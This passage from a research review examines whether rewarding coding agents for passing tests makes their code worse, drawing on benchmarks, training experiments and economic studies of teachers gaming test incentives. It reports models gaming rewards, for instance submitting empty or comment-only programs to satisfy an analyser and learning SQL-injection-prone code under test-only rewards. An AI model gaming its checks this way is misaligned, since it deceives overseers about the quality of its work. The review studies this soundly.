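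mass(f) = CC(f) · √SLOC(f),

where SLOC is its number of lines of code and CC is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. Erosion is then the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

A program might have one function of 100 lines and complexity 16, and ten functions of 16 lines and complexity 2. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and each small one has a mass of 2 × 4 = 8, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67. If a programmer splits the large function into five functions of complexity 3 or 4, erosion drops to zero. The drop is reasonable because the code has improved, but the cutoff is abrupt: none of the mass of a function of complexity 10 counts toward erosion, while all the mass of one of complexity 11 does.

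Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as checking whether a list is empty before a loop that would do nothing on an empty list anyway.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent added nearly identical branches for each new option instead of writing a helper function.

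#### Comparison with human projects

Long programs tend to get messier whoever writes them, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44 respectively. The human figures varied little with a project's popularity. Average erosion was 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in the best-known projects, so the gap doesn't depend on comparing agents with famous software.

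The verbosity comparison is slightly biased against agents, because the researchers designed the list of wasteful patterns to catch habits they had seen in agents' code. The definition of erosion doesn't have this bias, and the difference in erosion is nearly as large.

Agents' code also got worse faster. Erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.005 between sampled versions of the human projects. These rates are harder to compare than the averages, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while the human figures come from up to 30 versions sampled from a project's history. Some of those projects have two million lines of code. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, so decay over time isn't unique to agents.

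No maintainer read the agents' code, so the benchmark shows only that it has features programmers associate with code that is hard to maintain. As the programs grew, the share of checkpoints at which the agents passed the core-feature tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost of each checkpoint more than doubled. Messy code may be part of the reason, but later checkpoints can also be harder regardless of code quality. Giving an agent a clean version of the same program halfway through would separate the two explanations.

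#### Newer models

Successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed different paths. The table shows each model's average over the checkpoints.

| Code written by | Checkpoints with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
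| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| People (473 projects) | not applicable | 0.34 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's models wrote much cleaner code with each release while solving somewhat more of the checkpoints. Anthropic's models did not solve more checkpoints, and their code became slightly messier. Code can also get messier as correctness improves. Between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, two open models, the share of checkpoints with every test passed rose from 4.6% to 10.7%, while erosion rose from 0.72 to 0.76 and verbosity from 0.44 to 0.51.

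These differences may not come from the models alone, because each model ran in its own developer's command-line tool where one existed, and those tools include their own instructions. Still, the OpenAI results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that newer models write worse code. The maintainers in METR's study had found GPT-5 weaker on code quality than the Claude models, so how a developer's models rank can apparently change within a few releases.

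#### Asking for cleaner code

In the main runs, the prompt asked the agent only to solve the problem and keep track of the software it depended on. Orlanski and colleagues repeated the benchmark with three OpenAI models and a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, such as needless checks and over-engineering. GPT-5.5 wrote much tidier code with this prompt than by default. Its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average.

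This prompt made the code cleaner, but GPT-5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of checkpoints (18) with it, compared with 14.8% (29) without it. The drop was smaller for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3 Codex had none, so chance may account for part of it. Asking the agent to write a plan before coding improved the code less and also reduced the share of checkpoints where every test passed.

With either prompt, the code started in better condition but then got worse at about the same rate as before. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved slightly from start to finish when it had the list of bad habits. No problem had more than eight checkpoints, so we don't know whether code written with a good prompt would eventually become just as bad in a program that people extend for years.

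### Maintainers' criteria as a benchmark

METR's maintainers judged patches one at a time, which is too slow for testing every new model. Lu and colleagues at the AI company Cognition tried to set out in advance what maintainers would accept. For their benchmark, FrontierCode, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Each task gives the agent a short description and the project's general guidelines, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code.

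Several of the checks cover things that an ordinary test suite leaves out. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where useful tests should fail. It also checks which files the agent changed and how many lines it added, to see whether the patch stayed in scope. One language model reviews the patch for readability and style against the maintainer's written instructions. Another adapts the tests when a patch uses different function names, so that a good solution doesn't fail just because of its naming.

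The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, even if it meets criteria worth 95% of the total weight. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. Maintainers decide in roughly this way, although in a real project they would usually explain the problem and let the contributor fix it.

The maintainers also tested their own criteria. For each task, the author wrote a deliberately lazy or wrong solution to see whether it would pass, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail. These checks don't guarantee that the criteria are right, but most test suites never undergo them.

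In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on Diamond, the subset of the 50 hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, so its low Diamond score is due in large part to the choice of tasks. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at each level of reasoning effort and reported the average for its best level.

These scores are not directly comparable with METR's gap. A zero can mean the patch didn't work, broke something else, or worked but was written in a way the maintainer would refuse. The overall score doesn't separate these cases, so we can't read 13.4% as a measure of bad style. FrontierCode is better evidence about which models come closest to acceptable work than about how often unacceptable patches would still pass tests.

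#### The October 2026 version

Scores rose quickly over the summer, and by September several models had reached about 50% on the 100 hardest tasks in version 1.1. That version also gives a zero to runs that Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes as making unfair use of the internet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. It puts particular weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent could infer from the code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

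Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% at the October release, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. The other six models in the comparison lost 19 to 27 points each and ended at 28.6% or below. Models that had scored fairly similarly under the old criteria were now far apart, which suggests that much of the difference between the leading models and the rest is in how well they do work that the user didn't spell out. The larger tasks may also have widened the gap.

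The standard is now stricter than the one human programmers meet in practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition found edge cases that the human programmers had missed. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches, and we expect many merged human patches would score zero here. The 45.5% score measures the best model against an ideal patch. To compare it with a typical good patch, we would need a score for human contributors on the same tasks.

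Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and also trains its own coding models, so it has a commercial interest in how this benchmark ranks its competitors. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), it advertised its newest model with a FrontierCode score of 50.0%. But SWE-2 ranked lower on the new version of the benchmark, falling from third of eight on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, where it scored 23.9%. The benchmark may still be biased in subtler ways, such as toward the kinds of task that Devin's customers bring. This is hard to check because Cognition planned not to publish the original tasks, so that they would stay out of training data.

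Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes a version of FrontierCode 2.0 with 132 tasks. The benchmarking firm runs each task three times itself. This independent testing guards against favourable treatment when running the models, but Cognition still designed the benchmark.

### Why merge rates are a poor substitute

The number of AI-written changes that real projects merge is an imperfect measure of whether the code is acceptable, because the person who decides whether to merge a change is often the person who submitted it. The measure does have advantages, since millions of pull requests are public and a merge is a real decision with consequences.

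Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied merge rates around a suspension of Claude Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to the model for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark graded by tests. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. If Fable 5 wrote more acceptable code, the first group's merge rate should have dropped during the suspension and recovered afterward.

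Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua found no increase in this share across five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next.

Merge rates could hardly have shown whether the extra benchmark points improved the quality of real work, so this result leaves the question open. Before the upgrades, developers were already merging about 94% of their changes within a week, which left little room for a better model to raise the figure. Hua examined 2,019 of the pull requests more closely. In 95% of them, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened. A merge under these conditions shows that the developer considered the work finished,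 but not that anyone else read the code or that another programmer could maintain it.

Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already handle, which would also keep merge rates flat. We can't tell from either explanation whether the newer model's code was cleaner.

Raskin and colleagues' sample has the opposite problem, because they selected pull requests that maintainers had called slop. Projects merged only 11 of the 1,786 (0.6%), and more than 40% of the sample came from two projects. A merge rate for AI-written code can therefore be about 94% or below 1%, depending on who decides and how researchers choose the sample.

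To judge quality from merges, we would need changes reviewed by someone other than the author, and human-written changes that went through the same review. METR's study came closer by having maintainers judge AI-written and human-written patches without knowing who wrote them, but their decisions were hypothetical and no project had to maintain the code afterward.

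## Whether training on tests causes the gap in code quality

METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, but that gap has several possible causes besides the reward.

### Four other explanations

Models may write mediocre code because they learned from mediocre code. If so, the flaws should be present before training on tests and change little during it. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for one quality, measured with a type checker, a program that looks for missing or inconsistent labels on the kinds of data a function handles. Of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions to programming problems, 15.8% passed the checker at the start and 15.0% passed after training that rewarded only test results. Python programmers often leave these labels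 out, so the model probably learned the habit from their code. But the model's developer had already post-trained it before this experiment, so pretraining may not be the only source.

Another possibility is that the prompts never ask for good code. If so, asking should close most of the gap. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5's code became much tidier when the prompt listed bad habits to avoid. More general requests have done less. When Yao and colleagues told the 7-billion-parameter model to write maintainable code, the share passing the type checker rose only to 23.1%, and for a model with half a billion parameters it fell. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) gave four models a general instruction about quality and found more maintainability warnings in the code of all four. However, many of the prompts already named a quality requirement, so Kadam mostly measured the effect of a second request.

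The models may also do badly because they get a single attempt and no review. Kadam had each model write four versions and kept the one that ranked best, mainly on warnings from code analysers (programs that inspect code without running it). For Claude Opus 5.5, this cut maintainability warnings from 21 to about 15 per thousand lines. A second round of checking by a model acting as reviewer beat this selection in only 3 of 16 comparisons. Extra attempts help somewhat, but we don't know how much a human reviewer's comments would add.

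Finally, models may write poor code because the tasks are hard. If so, people's code should also get worse on harder tasks, and *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that it does. The study counted code smells, which are signs of poor design, in programs by four models and in human solutions to the same tasks. Smells increased with task complexity in both, and faster in the models' code, but the proportional difference between models and people showed no clear link to complexity. Difficulty therefore accounts for some of the smells, but it explains the gap between models and people only if the same task is harder for a model than for a person. In that case, stronger models should write cleaner code.

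### Quality across thirteen models

Kadam tested this on thirteen current models, as part of a project that began with a systematic review. The review covers 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026 on ways to improve the readability, efficiency or security of AI-written code. Of these, 526 also measured correctness, but only 70 measured either of the two qualities they weren't trying to improve, including 15 of the 124 studies of training methods. So when a study reports that training made code more secure, we usually can't tell whether the code also became harder to read.

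The review found no study that measures how code quality changes when reinforcement learning lengthens outputs or teaches models to exploit tests. A language model extracted the data and Kadam checked them. An independent coder agreed with about 86% of the entries in a sample. The counts are therefore approximate, but small errors wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

For the thirteen models, Kadam compared code quality with the share of problems solved in programming contests held after July 1, 2026. Models that solved more problems had far fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96). They also did better on two sets of security tests (0.95 and 0.97). The two measures of efficiency were almost unrelated to the share solved (0.22 and 0.15).

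The models that passed the most tests also wrote the cleanest code, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rewards for passing tests steadily made code worse. The reward could still lower quality while larger models, better data and other kinds of training raise it by more. Developers may also reward some models for code quality directly.

A correlation doesn't show which of two measures rises faster, so the result is compatible with quality improving more slowly than test scores, as it may have done in METR's data. Suppose one model passes the tests on 50% of tasks and maintainers accept its patches on 30%, while its successor passes on 80% and maintainers accept its patches on 45%. Quality has risen with capability, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 35.

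A large gap can remain in security. Kadam tested leading models on SusVibes, a set of tasks from real software projects, and each model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. Efficiency seems to stay about the same. Most tests penalize a slow program only if it runs out of time, so the covariance rule predicts little change in speed if faster programs are no more likely to pass.

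Kadam measured maintainability on all the programs, including those that failed their tests. We therefore can't tell whether stronger models also write cleaner code when we compare only passing programs, where METR found the gap.

### The same model with different rewards

Yao and colleagues trained copies of the same Qwen model on the same tasks with the same algorithm, changing only the reward. They rewarded one copy for passing tests, another for code in which an analyser found no faults, and a third for both. The analyser looked for security flaws on database tasks, and was a type checker on general programming problems. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on new tasks.

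| Reward | Database tasks: passed tests | Database tasks: no security flaw found | Programming problems: passed tests | Programming problems: passed type checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| Tests and analyser | 85.9% | 100% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

The database tasks concern SQL injection, a common security flaw. An unsafe program inserts the user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker can type a command of their own. A safe program passes the text separately, as data. With ordinary input, both versions return the same results and pass the same tests. After training on tests alone, the model almost always wrote the unsafe version. In two smaller models, the share of safe programs fell from 54.1% to 4.7% and from 45.9% to 8.2%.

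This is the clearest evidence that a test-only reward can make code worse. The analyser played no part in that run, so it serves as an audit measure. The copy trained on the analyser's verdicts ended at 100%, so reinforcement learning in general didn't cause the fall. The covariance rule would explain the fall if unsafe programs passed the tests slightly more often at the start, but Yao and colleagues don't report whether they did.

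The size of the fall is less certain because there were only 85 test tasks and the analyser tends to flag too much code. On a broader set of security problems, the share of safe programs from the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 39.0% to 34.8%.

The model trained on both rewards passed the type checker 92.3% of the time and passed the tests exactly as often as the model trained on tests alone. The low starting figure therefore wasn't due to the difficulty of writing code that passes the checker, since the model could learn to do so once the reward included it.

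### Paying for verification

A coding agent often writes its own test to check a patch before submitting it. A test that accepts anything is useless to the agent and to the maintainer who receives it. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether rewarding correct patches also improves these tests.

The researchers started from one 30-billion-parameter agent, fine-tuned on examples of bug repair, and trained copies of it on the same issues for the same number of updates. They rewarded one copy only for correct patches. For others, the reward also included a verification score. The researchers made faulty variants of the agent's patch, for example by altering a condition, and counted how many the agent's test caught. A test that accepted a wrong patch lost points. A correct patch always received a higher reward than an incorrect one, so the extra terms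 only affected rankings among correct patches or among incorrect ones.

The table gives two measures on 270 issues held out of training. The share resolved is the proportion of issues that the agent fixed on its first attempt, according to the benchmark's tests. Verification precision is the proportion of patches accepted by the agent's own test that are correct.

| Training | Issues resolved | Verification precision |
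|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting agent) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for correct patches | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Reward for correct patches and verification | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with extra credit for the checks that caught faults | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Under the correctness-only reward, the agent fixed more bugs, but its tests became only slightly more trustworthy. On a fixed collection of right and wrong patches, the share of wrong patches its tests rejected rose from 73.0% to 78.0%, compared with 87.4% under the full reward. The tests may have improved because an agent with a better test is more likely to produce a correct patch, which gives good testing a weak positive covariance with the reward.

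This is lag in the strict sense, because the full reward shows how much further the same agent's verification could have improved. Rewarding verification didn't reduce correctness here. The agent trained with the full reward resolved about nine more issues than the one trained with the correctness-only reward, though the difference is small and may be partly due to chance. The two goals can still compete. When Mohsin and colleagues gave correctness less weight, precision rose to 43.2%, but the share of issues resolved fell to 38.9%.

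### Tests that accept wrong programs

A weak test suite rewards some incorrect programs, so one might expect training to make those programs more common. Zhang (2026) tested this experimentally in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The main comparison was preregistered, meaning that its design and criterion for success were recorded before the results existed.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks, five times with each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs passed. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang then scored all the trained models on 292 new tasks, using the larger kind of test suite. Zhang had decided in advance to count an average loss below 1.5 percentage points as acceptably small.

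The models trained on weak tests finished 0.20 points behind, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. But the weak tests made training look more successful than it was, because they gave 8.37 points more reward. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and judged that 48% were truly wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

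Rewarding wrong programs did little harm because training doesn't favour a wrong program over a correct one that also passes. In about 12% of the groups with a passing program, every program that passed was wrong, so training did reinforce errors there. But the untrained model already made the same kinds of error, and the share of rewarded programs with these errors didn't grow. Two other small models gave similar results. Runs twice as long showed no growth either, although for one of the models the test could easily have missed a moderate rise.

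The flaw Egashira and colleagues planted in an arithmetic grader did far more damage, but it rewarded the same word on every task. The errors Zhang studied differed from task to task, and all 55 wrong programs in the largest cluster were different, so the model had no general trick to learn.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang) studied larger tasks in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real projects and found that about a quarter of the passing patches were wrong. They then added tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches and trained the model again. In the two runs they could compare, the retrained model passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model that had never trained on them. Its scores on two benchmarks didn't change detectably either, but the benchmarks' tests also accept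 wrong patches, so they may have missed an improvement.

Tests that reject correct work mattered more. The researchers found at least one in more than half of the tasks they audited. When they removed or repaired these tasks before training, benchmark scores were 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than with the original tasks. One faulty test required a warning to use exact wording that the bug report didn't give. All eight of the model's attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the project's original sentence passed. Training on that task rewards guessing or remembering the wording over an equally good repair that words the warning differently.

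Neither experiment measured readability. They suggest that letting some wrong programs pass the tests is not enough by itself to make a model's work worse on average, at least in small models and short runs.

### Analysers as graders

Because tests miss so much, a developer might reward a model for satisfying an analyser as well as for passing tests. Yao and colleagues' mixed reward worked well as measured by the analyser, but an analyser that has been used as the grader no longer works as an audit measure.

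If the reward comes only from an analyser, a model can earn it with a program that does nothing, because such a program has no faults to detect. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues' model learned to submit empty programs or only comments. In the main experiment, the smallest model trained on the type checker alone passed it 99.8% of the time but passed the tests 4.4% of the time, down from 19.7% before training. Adding tests to the reward removes this shortcut, since an empty program fails them.

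Working code that triggers few analyser warnings may still read poorly. Kadam trained two Gemma models with a reward that combined tests and analysers, and maintainability warnings fell by about 14 and 15 per thousand lines compared with a single attempt by the untrained models. But on a five-point scale, human raters scored the code only 0.07 points higher than the best of four untrained attempts, which is within the margin of error of 0.26. Feeding the analyser's warnings back to a model, without any training, also removed more than 60% of them. But for all four models Kadam tested, a judge model rated the resulting code below the best of four ordinary attempts. In a study of a system called CORE, described in Kadam's review, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had cleared the analyser's warnings.

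Training can also target simplicity more directly. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) combined fine-tuning on examples with training on preference pairs, and the resulting models wrote programs with fewer branches. This held among programs that passed all their tests, so the programs weren't simpler just because they left out work. Fewer branches usually make code easier to follow, but the study again measured success by the quality that the training had targeted.

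### The missing experiment

No study seems to have trained one model on tests alone and a matched copy with a different reward, then had maintainers review patches from before and after training without knowing which model wrote them. Yao and colleagues come closest, but they used an analyser instead of maintainers and short programs instead of changes to a real project. Mohsin and colleagues worked on real projects but measured the agent's tests, not whether a maintainer would accept the patch. Kadam had people rate the code but didn't train a model on tests alone.

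Maintainers could review passing patches from a model before and after it is trained only on tests. A higher rejection rate after training would mean the reward caused the increase, while an equal rate would mean the flaws predated the reward. The comparison should use tasks that every version of the model can solve, because a trained model also passes harder tasks, where anyone's code tends to be messier. Training another copy on both tests and maintainers' criteria, like those in FrontierCode, would show how much better the code could be than it is after test-only training.

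The main obstacle is probably the amount of reviewing required. Maintainers would have to review about 400 patches from each copy to detect a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40% with reasonable confidence, while METR's four maintainers reviewed 343 in total.

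## What measured incentives do to teachers and workers

In controlled experiments, researchers have offered some teachers a bonus for their pupils' test scores, left others on ordinary pay, and then compared the two groups on something the bonus didn't depend on, such as a different exam or the children's interest in learning. Economists had a theory of what the results would be before most of these experiments took place.

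### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output. Earlier theory treated a job as a single task and implied that employers should pay for results wherever they could measure them, with less weight on results that depend heavily on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that most jobs contain several tasks, so pay for one of them also changes how much attention the others get. A bonus for test scores may make a teacher work harder, but it may also lead the teacher to give up class discussion and essay writing in order to drill the skills on the exam.

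A small version of the model shows when each of these happens. A teacher puts effort e₁ into skills that the exam tests and effort e₂ into curiosity and good writing, which it doesn't test. The teacher earns a for each unit of e₁. Nobody pays for e₂, but the teacher cares about it, and each unit is worth m to them. Effort has a cost,

cost = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂.

The number γ, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. When γ is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, perhaps because both take up the same hours. When γ is negative, work on one makes the other easier, as when one well-prepared lesson serves both.

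The teacher chooses the two efforts to make ae₁ + me₂ − cost as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task costs exactly as much as it brings in:

a = e₁ + γe₂

m = e₂ + γe₁

Solving these for the two efforts gives

e₁ = (a − γm) / (1 − γ²)

e₂ = (m − γa) / (1 − γ²)

as long as both come out positive. The table sets m = 1 and varies the other two numbers.

| γ | Pay for tested skills (a) | Effort on tested skills (e₁) | Effort on untested skills (e₂) |
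|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The sign of γ determines whether a bonus for tested skills reduces effort on untested ones. With γ at 0.5, a bonus of 1 cuts effort on untested skills from 1 to 0.67, and a bonus of 2 cuts it to 0. At the same γ, a bonus below 0.5 changes effort on neither set of skills, because it is too small to make the teacher start on the tested ones. With γ at 0, the bonus leaves effort on untested skills at 1. With γ at −0.5, a bonus of 1 raises that effort from 1.33 to 2.

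The bonus can still benefit the school when e₂ falls. At γ = 0.5 and a = 1, the two efforts add up to 1.33, compared with 1 before, so a school that values them equally gets more of what it wants. If the school values untested skills twice as much as tested ones, the gain and the loss cancel, and if it values them more than that, the bonus leaves it worse off even before counting the cost of the bonus. In general, the break-even ratio is 1/γ, so the more the tasks compete, the less the school has to value the untested one for the bonus to backfire.

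Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best rate of pay for the measured task when the employer can't measure the other one at all. With the cost used here, their formula becomes

a = (b₁ − γb₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − γ²)),

where b₁ and b₂ are what an extra unit of each effort is worth to the employer, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is the amount of random error in the measure. Suppose that each effort is worth 2 and the measure has no error. If the tasks don't interact, the best rate is 2. If γ is 0.5, it is only 1. A noisier measure lowers the rate further, which is the older theory's point about luck.

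In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme example, the best bonus is zero. A homeowner hires a builder and can easily tell whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The builder is equally willing to spend an hour on speed or on these other qualities, and the job is worthless to the homeowner without some attention to detail. With any bonus for finishing on time, the builder would put all their effort into speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that contracts for commercial buildings often include a clause on timely completion, and they think this is because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

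In the model, the fixed sum works only because people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If teachers did only what they were paid for, a bonus for test scores would not displace any unpaid effort.

We can't tell from the theory whether γ is positive or negative in any actual job, so we need evidence.

### Score gains that stop at the rewarded test

In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with Texas's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carried no rewards or penalties and that classroom teachers didn't administer.

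Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one. Standard deviations allow comparison between tests, and in a typical distribution a gain of 0.1 moves a middling student past about 4% of the others. Students across the country improved by about as much on the national test as those in Texas. Texas beat the national trend in fourth-grade mathematics, but its gains in that subject were also much larger on the state test than on the national one.

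The tests also showed different trends in the gap between white and black students, which was shrinking quickly on the state test and widening slightly on the national one. Klein and colleagues suspect that schools with many poor and minority students spent the most time preparing for the state test. But some students were also getting nearly everything right on it, and a test that is too easy for the best students makes gaps look smaller than they are.

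In a separate check, about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools took the state test and, a few weeks later, three other tests. Individual students' scores on the state mathematics test and on another mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46. Such correlations are normally higher for school averages, but in these schools the averages had a correlation of only 0.02. A school's average on the state test therefore didn't predict its average on the other mathematics test, although the schools' averages on the three other tests agreed well with one another. Klein and colleagues warn that these 20 schools weren't representative of Texas, and with so few schools, a few unusual ones could distort the result.

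Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how their paper, published two weeks before a presidential election, seemed to contradict another team at the same research organisation, which had praised Texas's progress on the national test. The teams had asked different questions and used different methods. They disagreed about how much Texas children learned, which doesn't explain why the state test showed so much more progress than the national one. A more basic weakness of comparing the two tests is that they cover somewhat different material, so we wouldn't expect equal gains even from excellent teaching.

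Chicago offers better evidence because its policy began on a known date and other cities had no similar policy. From the 1996–97 school year, pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score on a city-run test in reading and mathematics, or go to summer school and perhaps repeat the year. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils met the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago with other large Midwestern cities and estimated that the policy raised scores on the city's test by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. On a separate Illinois state test, Chicago's scores kept rising at their earlier rate but didn't jump when the policy began.

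Jacob then looked at which questions pupils were getting right. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as arithmetic and by 1.7 points on harder ones such as estimation and word problems. The city's test put more weight on arithmetic than the state's did, so this pattern is consistent with teachers fitting their lessons to the city's test. In reading, the gains varied little by type of question but were larger at the end of the test, at 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions compared with 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob attributes this to stamina, since a child who knows that a bad result means summer school has a reason to concentrate until the end. Some of the reading gain was therefore effort on the day of the exam, which is not evidence for or against the idea that teachers neglected anything.

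Scores in science and social studies, which carried no consequences for Chicago's schools, also rose, but mathematics and reading scores rose two to four times as much. Performance on word problems also improved, but by less, so in both cases progress was slower but performance did not decline. The state test results are harder to interpret. That test had mattered most to Chicago's schools until about 1995, so schools may have moved their attention from it to the other test, as the model predicts when both require the same hours.

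Kentucky's results were similar. According to Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), Koretz estimated that a program rewarding teachers there raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined the rewards, but by much less on another test.

Some responses to high-stakes tests don't involve teaching. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheat on standardized tests in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that small changes in incentives strongly affect how often they do it. Jacob reports, though, that extra cheating could explain only a very small part of the rise in Chicago's scores. A larger change was in who took the test, as the share of pupils in special education, whose scores often didn't count, grew from 11.6% to 13.9%. Glewwe and colleagues cite a finding that school districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories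 on the days of important tests.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In Texas and Chicago, officials decided where the incentives applied, but in Kenya the schools were chosen at random. A Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 of 100 primary schools in the west of the country, and Glewwe and colleagues followed all 100. Schools could win for a high average score on the district's annual exams or for improving their average. Every upper-grade teacher in a winning school received a prize, ranging from bed linen to a suit and worth between 21% and 43% of a teacher's monthly salary. Of the 50 schools, 24 won something, so most teachers could feel they had a chance.

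The charity foresaw that schools might keep weak pupils away from the exam. It therefore counted every pupil enrolled at the start, and gave anyone who didn't sit the exam a score of 15 out of 100 in most subjects and 0 in English. Pupils who guessed at the multiple-choice questions could expect about 25.

By the second year, the schools in the program scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the formula that determined the prizes. About two-thirds of this came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, all among children already enrolled, and the dropout rate didn't change. The penalty for absence gave schools an easy way to raise their scores without improving teaching. Sitting the exam may still have been good for these pupils, since families had to pay a fee of about $2 for it.

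The remaining third came from higher scores, which rose by about 0.14 standard deviations on the district's exams. To check whether pupils had learned more, the charity also gave them its own exam, unconnected to the prizes. After allowing for earlier results, scores on that exam were 0.02 standard deviations lower in the program schools than in the others, effectively no difference.

Pupils' results on different kinds of question suggest a reason. The district's exams were almost all multiple choice, while the charity's exam that year mostly asked pupils to fill in a blank. On the charity exam's few harder multiple-choice questions, pupils in program schools did better than the others, and their advantage was larger than on the fill-in questions. In exam-preparation sessions, Kenyan teachers tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, and the program schools were 7.4 percentage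 points more likely to offer such sessions.

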